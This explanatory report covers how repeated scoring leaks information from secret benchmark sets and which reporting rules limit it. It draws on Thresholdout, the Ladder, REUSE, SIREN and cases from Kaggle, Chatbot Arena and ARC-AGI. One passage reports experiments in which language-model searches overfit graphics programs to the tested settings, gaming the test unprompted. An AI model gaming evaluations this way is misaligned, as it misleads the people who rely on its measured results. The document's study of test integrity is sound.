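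Short replies do limit the damage over a whole series of submissions. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain why in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. If the owner's replies total b bits, there are at most 2ᵇ different series of replies, so the developer can end up with at most 2ᵇ different submissions. Someone could in principle have listed all of these beforehand, so the bound for submissions fixed in advance applies to them. Because the logarithm of 2ᵇ is proportional to b, the error can grow no faster than √(b/n).

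A pass-or-fail reply carries one bit, while a score from 0 to 100 carries up to 6.7 bits. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) gives a version of the bound with exact constants. With 100 tasks and 95% confidence, twelve pass-or-fail replies can inflate a score by at most about 25 points, whatever strategy the developer uses. For twelve full scores the limit is about 54 points, which gives no protection to a test on which guessing gets 50%. The majority vote stays far below both limits, reaching about 61% after twelve scores on 100 yes-or-no tasks.

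How much a developer learns from pass-or-fail replies also depends on the pass mark. If the owner sets it at 70, a random answer sheet almost always fails, and the developer learns almost nothing from a long series of fails. A developer whose model scores about 70 would often get both passes and fails, and could learn from each.

### What makes it stronger

The most damaging thing an owner can add to a score is a list of which answers were right. On a test of 100 yes-or-no questions, a developer could then answer yes to all of them, change the ones marked wrong to no, and score 100% on its second attempt.

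Scores by topic reveal more than a total score but less than a score for each task. If the owner divides the 100 tasks into ten topics and reports a score for each topic, the developer can run the majority vote separately on each group of ten. After twenty submissions, the developer scores about 87%, compared with 64% if it receives only the total. Many test owners publish scores by topic because users want to know what a model is good at.

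*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies how such breakdowns affect the number of tasks a benchmark needs. It considers a cautious owner who reports only the best result so far, but lets users weight the categories as they like. With a fixed number of categories, the number of tasks needed for accurate results grows like log k, where k is the number of submissions. Once the number of categories is a large enough multiple of log k, the number of tasks needed grows like √k, because many more submissions can be the best at something, and each of them gives the developer new information. For 1,000 submissions, log k is about 7, so the number of categories need not be large, although the theorem doesn't specify the multiple.

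Allouah and Duchi also attacked four existing sets of language model tests with random mixtures of two models, as in the programming example. In one condition, the attacker saw a mixture's overall score only if it set a new record. In the other, the attacker saw a mixture's category scores unless an earlier submission had matched or beaten it in every category. On average, the final mixture came first on the reused tasks but not on held-back tasks in 95% of trials with category scores and 48% with overall scores. On one of the four sets, the figures were 99% and under 1%. No mixture came first on the held-back tasks in any trial.

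The attacks used 2,048 submissions on one set and 32,768 on each of the others, far more than an owner of secret tasks would normally allow. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development. Their result is still a good reason for an owner to publish score breakdowns for a practice set but only a total score for the secret one.

A limit on submissions works only if the owner can tell developers apart, because ten accounts with ten submissions each provide the same 100 scores as one account with 100. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that opening a new account for each submission defeats even the Ladder, Blum and Hardt's rule for reporting scores safely. Some entrants seem to have used multiple accounts in ToothFairy2, a medical imaging challenge that counted only each team's latest submission. Its organisers, quoted in *Revisiting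 the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026), later found several accounts with identical scores on many test cases, which is implausible for models trained independently. The account holders did not reply to questions, and the organisers removed the duplicates.

Developers can also automate the trial and error. In Gallego's experiments, three language models repeatedly rewrote programs for a graphics chip, and the search kept a new version only if it scored higher than the last. Of 53 final programs that beat their starting point by at least 5%, 16 (30%) failed to show a comparable gain on a setting that the search had never used. Gallego judged two of the 16 harmless, because the hardware left no room for improvement there. The search had tuned the other 14 to the tested settings, although nobody had told the models to game the test.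 One of these ran about eight times as fast as the original on the tested case but 10% slower than the original on the new one.

This is limited evidence about scores alone, because the models received a separate speed for each setting and their programs could read which setting they were running on. Gallego also ran each combination of model and task only once, on a single type of chip. The experiment does show that an automatic search readily exploits whatever feedback it gets. Such a search can also use up scores much faster than a team of people, so a limit that is generous for a team may be far too loose for a developer that trains directly on the score.

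### A limit that no reporting method can beat

An owner can resist these strategies up to a point by reporting something other than the plain score. The 2014 paper by Dwork and colleagues shows that adding random noise to each reply raises the number of adaptive questions (ones that may depend on earlier replies) that n tasks can support from roughly n to roughly n². Hardt gives the same figure for the reusable holdout, a method built on this idea. Two further results show that no practical method can go much beyond n² if the guarantee has to hold against every possible questioner.

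Two results limit how many questions the owner can answer accurately from a random sample of n items. The questions are about what share of a population has some property, such as "What share of all possible tasks does this model solve?", and the answers must be close to the truth for the whole population. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proves that no efficient method can accurately answer about n³ adaptive questions. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowers this limit to about n², which matches what adding noise can achieve. Doubling the number of tasks therefore allows about four times as many questions.

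The proofs borrow a technique for catching film pirates. A distributor marks each customer's copy differently, so that if several customers splice their copies together, the distributor can still trace at least one of them. In the proofs, the hidden items correspond to the customers, and the owner's replies correspond to the pirated copy. The questioner designs its questions so that accurate replies contain evidence of which items are in the sample. In Hardt and Ullman's version, the questioner identifies one item with about n² questions and repeats this until it has found nearly all n items, which takes about n³ questions. Steinke and Ullman use a code that finds them all with about n² questions in total. The questioner can then ask about a property on which the sample is badly unrepresentative, such as the accuracy of a model that solves exactly these tasks and no others.

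The results depend on the existence of one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse), as does most of modern cryptography. The questioner uses them to encrypt its questions so that the owner can't learn anything from the questions about items outside its sample. The owner must also be limited to a realistic amount of computing, because Dwork and colleagues found a method that can answer exponentially many adaptive questions in time exponential in the length of an item's description. Finally, the number of possible items must be vastly larger than the sample, which is true of almost any test written in ordinary language. If the item descriptions are long enough, on the order of n² bits, Steinke and Ullman need neither the cryptography nor the limit on computing.

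Unlike a typical developer, the questioner in these proofs wants the owner to fail, chooses its questions only for that purpose, and knows the whole population from which the owner drew the sample. Theorists assume such an opponent because, as *On Differential Privacy and Adaptive Data Analysis with Bounded Space* (2023) explains, a method that stays accurate against a hostile questioner stays accurate against everyone. But a method that fails against this opponent may still work well for years with developers who only want a better model.

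The questioner's knowledge of the population is the most artificial part of the set-up, since someone who already has it would hardly need to ask. *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model* (2023) raises this objection and largely answers it. The paper splits the opponent into one party who chooses the population and another who asks the questions without knowing anything about it beforehand. The task remains hard for the owner, although the proof needs the stronger assumption that public-key cryptography exists. The hardness therefore persists without the unfair advantage, but it still depends on an opponent who is trying to break the test.

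The n² limit is the most submissions a guarantee can cover, but it is a poor predictor of when a test will fail. For 100 tasks, n² is 10,000, which is about ARC-AGI's total number of submissions. This match means little, because the theorems give only how the limit grows with n, not the constant that multiplies n². ARC's organisers also reported plain scores, for which the guarantee ends much sooner, at a number of submissions proportional to n.

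## Can score reporting be designed so that a hidden test is reusable?

An owner can reduce score leakage by adding random noise to the scores, publishing only clear improvements, or giving fewer and shorter replies. The methods with the strongest mathematical guarantees need thousands of tasks. An owner with only 100 tasks gets more protection from simple rules, such as allowing few submissions and replying only with pass or fail.

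### Differential privacy

Researchers developed differential privacy to let organisations publish statistics about a group of people without revealing any one person's data. In a secret set, the tasks take the place of the people. A reporting method is differentially private if replacing any one task with another hardly changes the probability of any reply.

In symbols, let A be the reporting method, and let S and S′ be two task sets that differ in a single task. A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set Y of possible replies,

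P[A(S) ∈ Y] ≤ e^ε · P[A(S′) ∈ Y] + δ

The number δ allows for rare exceptions and can be zero. If δ = 0 and ε = 0.1, any reply is at most about 10.5% more likely with one set than with the other, because e^0.1 ≈ 1.105.

Such replies are of little use for fitting a model to the set. Suppose a developer uses them to choose a final model. If one secret task had been replaced with a fresh one, the replies would have had almost the same probabilities, so the developer would have been almost as likely to choose the same model. The removed task would then be new to that model, so the model can't be much better at tasks in the set than at tasks outside it. With δ = 0, its expected score on the set is at most e^ε times its expected score on fresh tasks. If ε = 0.1, a developer who is only guessing on yes-or-no tasks can expect to score at most about 55% on the set, whatever strategy they use.

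Dwork and colleagues rely on two further properties in their 2015 paper. First, nothing the developer does with the replies afterwards weakens the guarantee. Second, the total ε is at most the sum of the ε values for each reply, even when each submission depends on earlier replies. Ten replies with ε = 0.01 each therefore have a total ε of at most 0.1.

The usual way to achieve differential privacy is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and tails that fall off exponentially. Replacing one of n tasks changes a score by at most 1/n, so noise with an average size of σ gives ε = 1/(σn) for each reply. For one score on 100 tasks with ε = 0.1, σ is 0.1, or 10 percentage points. To keep the total ε at 0.1 over 100 scores, σ must be 10, or 1,000 percentage points. An owner who adds noise to every score will therefore soon be reporting scores that are almost entirely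 noise.

### How Thresholdout works

Thresholdout, the algorithm behind the reusable holdout, avoids most of this cost by using the secret set's score only when it differs clearly from a score the developer already has. The owner needs a practice set, which developers can see, and a secret set from the same source. It chooses a threshold T, a noise rate σ and a budget B, and then follows these steps:

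1. Draw Laplace noise with an average size of 2σ and add it to T. The result is a hidden threshold.
2. When a submission arrives, check the budget. If nothing is left, stop replying.
3. Otherwise, score the submission on both sets. Add fresh noise with an average size of 4σ to the hidden threshold, for this comparison only.
4. If the gap between the two scores is no larger than the noisy threshold, reply with the practice score. This costs nothing.
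5. If the gap is larger, reply with the secret score plus noise with an average size of σ. Subtract one from the budget and draw a new hidden threshold.

Suppose T is 4 points. A developer whose model scores 64% on the practice set and 62% on the secret set will normally get the reply 64%. The developer could have calculated that number itself, so it learns only that the two scores roughly agree. Another developer has trained its model on the practice tasks, and the model scores 80% on them but 62% on the secret set. This developer gets a reply near 62%, and the budget falls by one. Because the comparison is noisy, a developer can't work out the secret score by varying its practice score slightly until the reply changes.

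Developers who don't overfit to the practice set can therefore submit many times. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with n secret tasks, the number of accurate replies can grow exponentially in n as long as the number of disagreements grows more slowly than n².

A public practice set can fill this role only if it is as difficult as the secret set. If the secret tasks are 10 points harder, almost every honest submission will use up budget. The proof still holds if any other estimate replaces the practice score, so an owner could subtract a known difference in difficulty or ask developers to predict their own scores. Dwork and colleagues also describe a one-sided version that reacts only when the practice score is higher than the secret score.

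A test of the method used a simulated analyst who reuses a holdout. The training set and the holdout each had 10,000 items, and each item had 10,000 random attributes and a random label of +1 or −1. The analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, with at least a minimum strength in each. The analyst then combined the ones with the strongest correlations in the training set into a classifier.

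Because the labels were random, no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. But a classifier with 500 attributes scored over 63% on the ordinary holdout, averaged over 100 runs. When the analyst could consult the holdout only through Thresholdout, the classifier essentially didn't overfit to it, and the reported accuracy was off by at most about 4 points, the threshold. In a second simulation, 20 attributes carried a weak real signal, and the analyst could still build a good classifier.

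This shows that the method can work on a large holdout with an analyst who is careless rather than hostile. The settings were less strict than the proof requires, and the noise was Gaussian instead of Laplace. The proof's settings are impractical. The theorem requires about 1.4 million tasks to keep 100 replies within 10 points of the truth with 95% confidence, while allowing just one disagreement. Dwork and colleagues say they did not intend these values for direct use.

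### The price of the noise

The privacy cost of Thresholdout follows from a short lemma in the same paper:

ε = 2B/(σn)

The factor of 2 is there because the owner pays once for the comparisons and once for the noisy replies. Solving for the noise gives σ = 2B/(εn). With ε = 0.1 and a budget of ten disagreements, the owner needs the following amounts:

| Secret tasks | σ | Average noise in a reply | Average noise added for each comparison |
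|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 200 points | 800 points |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 20 points | 80 points |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 2 points | 8 points |
| 100,000 | 0.002 | 0.2 points | 0.8 points |

With 100 tasks, the noise in a reply is on average twice as wide as the scale from 0 to 1. This makes the comparison nearly random, so the budget would run out after about twenty submissions whether or not anyone had overfitted.

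Even 10,000 tasks are barely enough. The replies are precise, but with T at 4 points, about a third of submissions with no gap would use some of the budget. Raising T to 20 points would reduce this to about 5% but miss many gaps of 10 or 15 points.

With 100 tasks, even a budget of one disagreement requires 20 points of noise in the reply. If ε is raised to 1, a budget of ten requires the same amount of noise, but e¹ is about 2.7, so the guarantee would no longer rule out a guesser scoring 100%. Dwork and colleagues also prove a version of the lemma in which the noise grows with √B instead of B. With δ at one in a million, this version requires less noise only for budgets above about 116.

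### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for leaderboards, where people mostly want to know the best result so far. The owner chooses a step η, such as 5 points. If a submission beats the best published score by more than η, the owner publishes its score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise, the owner repeats the old best. With a 5-point step and a published best of 50, the owner reports 50 for a submission that scores 53 and 55 for one that scores 56.

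This reveals little because the published score can't rise many times. With a step of 5 points, it can increase at most about 20 times between 0 and 100, however many submissions arrive. The timing and size of each increase determine the whole series of replies, so far fewer series are possible than with plain scores. This limits the error in the same way as short replies do.

After k submissions on n tasks, the chance that the published best differs from the true best by more than ε + η is at most

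exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) · ln(4k/η) + 1)

Here ε is a margin of error, not the privacy parameter. A smaller step allows more increases and so leaks more, while a larger step makes the published score coarser. With the best step size, ten submissions and 95% confidence, the error can be as large as 65 points for 100 tasks, which gives no protection, and 14 points for 10,000 tasks.

The bound is more useful when there are many submissions. With 10,000 tasks, going from ten submissions to 1,000 raises the bound only from 14 to about 16 points. If 1,000 submissions instead receive plain scores in whole per cent, the corresponding limit is about 48 points. The Ladder guarantees an accurate score only for the best submission, so it avoids the hardness results that limit other methods to about n² adaptive questions.

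It performs better in practice than the bound guarantees. Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the step automatically, based on how much the new submission's task-by-task results differ from the old best's. If two models disagree on 20 of 100 tasks, the new one has to solve about five more than the old one. In simulated attacks with 4,000 yes-or-no labels, this version kept the error no larger than the best of the same number of random answer sheets would produce by luck. On 100 tasks, this would mean a score of about 62.5% after 100 submissions, instead of the 79% that the majority vote reaches with plain scores.

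They also replayed 1,785 submissions from 200 teams in a Kaggle competition on photo quality, this time scoring them with the Ladder. Only a few neighbouring places in the top ten changed, and the differences were not statistically significant. The Ladder therefore seems to do little harm to honest competitors. But this competition had shown little overfitting to begin with, so the replay couldn't be used to measure how much the Ladder helps.

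According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, if the owner runs a separate Ladder for each team, the number of tasks needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds, ignoring logarithmic factors. This number also grows with the cube of the precision, so halving the error takes eight times as many tasks. Blum and Hardt suggest instead running one Ladder for each place on the leaderboard, which doesn't require knowing who submitted what.

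Reporting category scores also weakens the protection. Allouah and Duchi prove that, in the worst case, this holds even if the owner only names the approximate winner under each weighting of the categories. In one of their attacks, a submission got feedback only if it won by at least half a point. The attacker still produced a false winner in 66.8% of trials when any weighting of the categories could count, compared with 8.4% when only the overall score did.

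### Replying only with a decision

Dwork and colleagues describe another method, SparseValidate, which gives yes-or-no answers and stops after a fixed number of yeses. Like the Ladder, it works by keeping the number of possible reply histories small.

In an extreme version of this idea, which suits a small test set well, the owner replies only with pass or fail, and a developer must stop after its first pass. The developer has therefore seen only fails before each new attempt, so it could have listed all its submissions in advance. This means the bound for fixed submissions applies even if the developer changes its model after every fail. On 100 tasks, twelve attempts can inflate a score by at most about 18 points with 95% confidence, or about 25 points if the developer can continue after a pass.

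With a pass mark of 70, a model whose true ability is below 52 is therefore very unlikely to pass in twelve attempts. The usual gain is smaller than this 18-point limit. The highest-scoring of twelve random answer sheets gains about 8 points on average.

The rule is frustrating for developers because they don't learn how close they came. They need a practice set to find out what to improve.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) extends the counting of histories to systems that improve themselves automatically. In each round, a program proposes changes to an AI system, and the paper's method, REUSE, decides whether to adopt one. The program learns only this decision. REUSE counts the tasks that only the new version solves and the tasks that only the old version solves, then calculates how likely such a result would be if the new version were no better.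 It requires more evidence as the number of rounds and the number of decision histories that could have occurred increase. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, every change it adopts over the whole run is a real improvement.

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a program that classifies forest types from map data. A small language model proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds, and they repeated the process 30 times. With 2,000 test items, a rule that always adopted the best-looking change adopted 75 false improvements, about 19% of the changes it adopted. REUSE adopted none. The final programs were about equally good, with gains of 7.04 points under the simple rule and 7.02 under REUSE.

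False improvements did little harm to the final result in this experiment, since the simple rule reached the same result. They matter more to an owner who has to certify that a particular new version is better. The experiment covers only one kind of task, and Sun and colleagues leave coding agents and language model training to future work.

With 100 tasks, REUSE is very strict. Suppose a developer submits one version per round, and each version differs from the last accepted one on 20 tasks. To keep the overall error rate at 5%, the owner can accept a new version in the first round only if it wins at least 16 of these 20 tasks, a net gain of 12 points. If the owner has accepted one version by the eleventh round, the next must win all 20. The owner can therefore use a set of this size to certify one or two large improvements, but not a series of small ones.

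### Tighter bounds and a simple baseline

The noise-based guarantees look weak partly because the proven bounds are conservative. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2020) combines several techniques to tighten the bound for Gaussian noise, and compares it with the simplest alternative, splitting the data into batches and using each batch once.

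Splitting the tasks into separate batches, one for each question, often gives a smaller error than adding noise to the scores. For ten adaptive questions with 95% confidence, the bound for adding noise gives an error of about 11 points on 10,000 tasks, while splitting the same tasks into ten batches of 1,000 gives 5.5 points. With only 100 tasks, neither method is useful, because the noise bound exceeds 100 points and batches of ten tasks give an error of 55. In theory, adding noise is better when there are many questions, because the number of tasks it needs grows with the square root of the number of questions, while splitting needs tasks in direct proportion. Splitting has another advantage for secret tasks, since each developer receives each task only once.

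The error bound for Gaussian noise can't get much tighter. Rogers and colleagues built a hostile series of questions and found that the actual error on 5,000 items was within a factor of 2.5 of the bound. Any large improvement therefore has to rely on most developers not being hostile.

Their method, Guess and Check, takes advantage of this. The owner hides part of the data and uses the rest, in any way they like, to guess a score and a margin of error, then checks the guess against the hidden part. If the guess passes, the owner releases it, and the developer learns little about the hidden part. If it fails, the owner releases a rounded score from the hidden part and has to allow wider margins from then on.

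In simulations with up to 40,000 questions, Guess and Check answered about a hundred times as many questions as the best worst-case bound for Gaussian noise allowed. In one run with 30,000 items, only four checks failed in 40,000 questions, and the guaranteed margin was almost always within a factor of two of the actual error. It started to beat splitting at about 2,000 items, so it could suit a large set of cheap items, but not 100 expensive tasks.

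### Correcting for the winner's curse

Sometimes the test's owner cannot control how people search for a high score and can only correct the score they report. Reporting only the best of many attempts, such as different prompts, inflates the score, an effect known as the winner's curse.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction called SIREN. The developer first finishes its search and freezes a shortlist of candidates. The evaluator then randomly splits tasks that were not used in the search into two halves. It uses the candidates' scores on one half to give each candidate a weight, and the other half to calculate their weighted average score. It repeats this with ten random splits and averages the results. A statistical simulation gives the margin of error, including the uncertainty from choosing the weights.

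The experiments tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, using eleven open models, four search budgets and two methods of searching for prompts. This gave 44 cases for each combination of subject and search method. Reporting the winner's score overstated performance by an average of 1.0 to 3.1 points, depending on the combination, while SIREN's average error was between −0.2 and +0.1 points. SIREN correctly showed whether the tuned system was better than the untuned one in 167 of the 176 cases, compared with 109 for the winner's score.

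This comparison favours SIREN because every method was measured against the score that SIREN aims to estimate. In the experiments, a candidate that scored 10 points higher than another got only about 10% more weight, so SIREN's result was close to the plain average of the shortlist. Some of the winner's apparent excess was therefore a real advantage over the average candidate.

Another of their comparisons isolates the effect of luck better. The researchers chose a single winner on half the tasks, scored it on the other half, and averaged the scores over ten splits. The ordinary winner's score was 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than this average in all four combinations, which suggests that the winner's curse itself inflated that score by a little under one point.

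SIREN, by Zhang and colleagues, requires a frozen shortlist and evaluation tasks that the search didn't use. It therefore handles one final choice, but not a developer who returns every month with a model shaped by earlier scores. For a small secret set, it is simpler to have the developer choose its best version on the practice set and submit only that one.

### Simpler rules for a small set

According to Blum and Hardt, Kaggle in 2015 mainly limited how often teams could submit. It also rounded scores and kept part of the test set for the final ranking. In the photo competition, the running leaderboard used 3,600 items and the final ranking used the other 8,400. The final ranking was more reliable because nobody had received scores on those items, but running leaderboard scores could still become inflated.

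The next table shows the most that twelve submissions can inflate a score under different rules, with 95% confidence. These limits hold for any strategy, as long as the tasks stay secret.

| What the owner reports | Limit with 100 tasks | Limit with 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Each score in whole per cent | 54 points | 5.4 points |
| Each score rounded to the nearest 10% | 40 points | 4.0 points |
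| The best score so far, using the Ladder | 66 points | 14 points |
| Pass or fail each time | 25 points | 2.5 points |
| Pass or fail, ending at the first pass | 18 points | 1.8 points |
| All twelve scores together at the end | 18 points | 1.8 points |
| One score for one submission (no retries) | 14 points | 1.4 points |

These are upper limits, and known attacks do less damage. The Ladder comes last because its proven limit is loose for short series, not because it leaks more than plain scores.

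A cap on submissions helps under every reporting rule and reduces exposures and running costs. Rounding scores to the nearest 10% helps less than switching to pass or fail, and it hides real differences between models. Delaying the release of scores works well within a round because no submission can depend on another's score. But developers can use the scores in the next round once they are released, so the protection doesn't extend to later models.

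A developer can evade a limit of one attempt per model by calling every small change a new model. A yearly limit per developer is harder to evade, as long as the test's owner checks who is behind each account.

For the body's 100 programming tasks, the best arrangement is probably one submission per developer in each round, with all total scores released together at the end. Each developer can use a public practice set to choose which version to send. The remaining 14 points of uncertainty come from testing on 100 tasks, and no reporting rule can remove them. If developers need second chances, for example because a model must pass a safety test before release, the body can allow a few pass-or-fail attempts that end at the first pass. Noise-based methods make sense only for sets of many thousands of inexpensive tasks.

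None of these rules helps once the tasks have leaked, and only new tasks can then restore the measurement. Sun and colleagues state that the test set must be independent of everything that shapes the search, apart from the decisions the owner reports. If a model has trained on the secret tasks and now solves 90 instead of 50, it passes on the first attempt, and the Ladder reports its score as a new record. Thresholdout may detect a gap between the practice score and the secret score, but it then returns the inflated secret score. As Gallego notes, a test item stops measuring what it should once the system being optimised has access to it.

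## How much overfitting to hidden tests has been measured?

Most studies of reused tests have found far less overfitting than the theoretical worst case. The best studies cover competitions in which many people tried to build accurate models and few, if any, tried to exploit the test. They are weaker evidence about developers who can test dozens of versions of a model and choose which score to publish. No study appears to have measured the effect on a small set of calibration tasks.

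### Kaggle competitions and rebuilt image tests

The broadest evidence comes from *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), which covers more than a hundred Kaggle competitions over several years. During each competition, Kaggle scored teams on one hidden set to produce a running leaderboard. It used a separate hidden set only once, for the final ranking. Teams that had overfitted to the first set would have done worse on the second. The researchers compared the two rankings and, somewhat to their surprise, found little evidence of substantial overfitting. This held across different types of data, models and scoring rules.

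The comparison is a good test of score leakage, but Kaggle differs from a small secret set in two ways that make the result too reassuring. Prizes depended on the final set, so a team that fitted its model to the running leaderboard hurt its own chances. A developer who advertises a score on a reused test has no such reason to avoid fitting to it. Kaggle's sets could also be large. The photo competition that Blum and Hardt replayed used 3,600 items for its running leaderboard, and luck affects a score six times as much with only 100 tasks.

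Image recognition researchers have reused tests for longer, comparing their models on the same ImageNet test for years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and a smaller test, CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new ImageNet set and by 3 to 15 on the new CIFAR-10 set.

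The pattern across models suggests that something other than overfitting caused these drops. If years of reuse had inflated the scores, the newest models should have lost the most, since their designers had the most earlier results to build on. But the ranking of the models barely changed, and models that did better on the old test led by slightly more on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder.

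In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the 11.7-point drop in ImageNet accuracy to a subtle error in how the new test set was built. The team behind the new set had matched its images to the old ones by how often people agreed with the label. They estimated each frequency from only a few people, and the noise in these estimates made the chosen images harder than they appeared. After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this, only 3.6 points of the drop remained unexplained. An owner who writes a parallel set for 100 secret tasks could easily make a similar error and mistake a difference in difficulty for a leak.

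### Why reuse did so little damage

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) offer an explanation in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. They found that ImageNet models get the same images right and the same images wrong much more often than their accuracy alone would predict. Submitting another similar model therefore gives its developer little new information and few new chances to score well by luck.

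Suppose a developer submits 100 variants of a model to the body's 100 programming tasks. All the variants solve the same 45 tasks and fail the same 45, and each has a 50% chance of solving each of the remaining 10. The scores then have a standard deviation of 1.6 points, and the best variant should score about 54. If the variants instead had an independent 50% chance on all 100 tasks, the best would score about 62.5. Even a developer who could work out which variant to use for each task would score only 55, because the variants differ on only 10 tasks.

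Feldman and colleagues' work on tests with many possible answers adds a second reason. ImageNet has 1,000 labels, so learning that an answer is wrong reveals little about the correct one.

Similarity between models can still protect against overfitting when a developer has a large budget. Mania and colleagues also found high agreement among models produced by large automatic searches over training settings. But a developer who deliberately mixes very different models weakens this protection, because the models' results differ on more tasks. Detailed feedback is also riskier than a total score, and an automatic search like those in Gallego's experiments readily exploits it. The Kaggle and ImageNet results therefore suggest that ordinary development does little harm to a large test, but they don't cover a developer who trains on detailed feedback or hides its worse scores.

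### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of large developers receiving private scores is Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into a score for each model. Arena is not a secret set, because the prompts come from the public and developers receive many of them through their APIs, but it shows what can happen when a developer decides which of its scores to publish.

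*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. The team identified 27 unreleased models that Meta was testing there shortly before it released Llama 4 in 2025, and another 10 from Google in the first three months of that year. Developers with this access could test many versions, publish the best score and withdraw the rest.

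Singh and colleagues tested how much scores vary by chance by entering two identical copies of one of Cohere's models without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so a 17-point gap between identical models is unsurprising. If Meta's 27 models had all been identical, with margins of the same size, the highest-scoring one would still have scored about 20 points above its true level. A 20-point lead corresponds to winning about 53% of votes, a small advantage that can still move a model up several places.

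Real variants also differ in quality. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them. Some of that difference is probably real, and choosing the better version is normal product development. But the published score will still be too high on average because of the winner's curse. Singh and colleagues also simulated picking the best of several variants, but their figures conflict. Their summary gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 from twenty. The experiment with identical copies is better evidence of how much luck alone can add.

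That spring, the organisers denied treating anyone unfairly. They said that they had described their policy on testing unreleased models publicly since March 2024, that any developer could submit more models, and that it made no sense to publish scores for models nobody could use. Their reply bears on whether they favoured large companies, but the statistical problem exists even with equal access. A leaderboard that shows only each developer's best score overstates every developer's performance, especially for those who test the most models. Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score and capping the number of private variants, for example at three at a time.

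### Better scores from training on similar prompts

Private testing also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with published weights had together received 29.7%. Old prompts help predict new ones because visitors ask many of the same questions. In a sample of prompts sent to Cohere, 7.3% of those from December 2024 were repeated word for word in January.

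To measure how useful this data is, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, keeping the amount of training fixed and changing only the share that came from Arena. They compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult Arena prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge, and also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena prompts | MMLU score |
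|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while general knowledge stayed about the same. Singh and colleagues interpret this as a sign of overfitting to Arena. But the model may have become better at answering the kinds of questions Arena's visitors ask, which would be a real improvement for them. MMLU can't show which explanation is right, because choosing among four answers is very different from writing a good reply. The gain may well carry over to fresh Arena prompts, unlike a gain from adaptive overfitting, and still be useless elsewhere.

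If the owner of a secret set compares it only with a parallel set, they can't detect this kind of specialisation, because a specialised model does equally well on both. The specialisation matters a great deal to someone who wants to know how capable a model is in general, but less to a body that is checking evaluators, because the evaluators all run the same specialised model and a competent evaluator should still reproduce the reference value.

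### Five years with the same 100 puzzles

The first version of ARC-AGI is the longest documented case of heavy reuse of a small hidden set. Its 100 private puzzles were used to produce roughly 10,000 scores between 2020 and 2024. The true number may be higher, because Chollet and colleagues count 17,789 entries in 2024 alone, though some may not have produced a score. Entries in the 2024 contest ran on a machine without internet access, so they could not send out the text of the puzzles.

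Later versions kept both hidden tiers, the semi-private set for models behind an API and the private set for contests:

| Version | Semi-private set | Private set | Best contest score on private tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 100 puzzles | 100 puzzles | 20% in 2020, 33% in 2023, 55.5% in 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 120 puzzles | 120 puzzles | 24% in 2025, 91% in 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 55 games | 55 games | 73% in 2026 |

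The best score on the first version rose by only 13 points between 2020 and 2023, whereas strong score leakage should have pushed results up year after year. A much larger rise was possible, because 49 of the 100 puzzles had each been solved by at least one team in the 2020 contest. Someone who had all those entries, and could learn from scores which one to trust on each puzzle, would have reached 49%, but nobody came close to this for three years.

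Scores then jumped by more than 20 points in 2024. Chollet and colleagues credit new methods, especially test-time training, in which a system adjusts its model to each puzzle's examples before answering. Results on other puzzles suggest that most of the gain was real. The best entry on the semi-private set scored 53.6%, close to the contest's 55.5% on the private set, which was the only set on which contest entrants had been receiving scores. This evidence is indirect, because the two leaderboards had different entries and the semi-private one allowed about a thousand times as much computing.

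The system built by the ARChitects, the team that won the 2024 contest, scored 53.5% on the private puzzles and solved 72.5 out of 100 public ones. Overfitting to the private puzzles would make the private score unusually high, yet it was the lower of the two. A modest effect could still be hidden if the public puzzles were easier or the team had tuned its system to them. Luck probably added a few points to the winning scores over the years, but the record doesn't show the large inflation that 10,000 scores could in theory have produced.

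### Training on the puzzle format

By the end of 2025, ARC-AGI's organisers had become more worried about models that had practised on similar puzzles, which they believed was happening with the first two versions. Their claim is plausible, but they say in *ARC Prize 2025* that they can't measure how much this practice raises scores.

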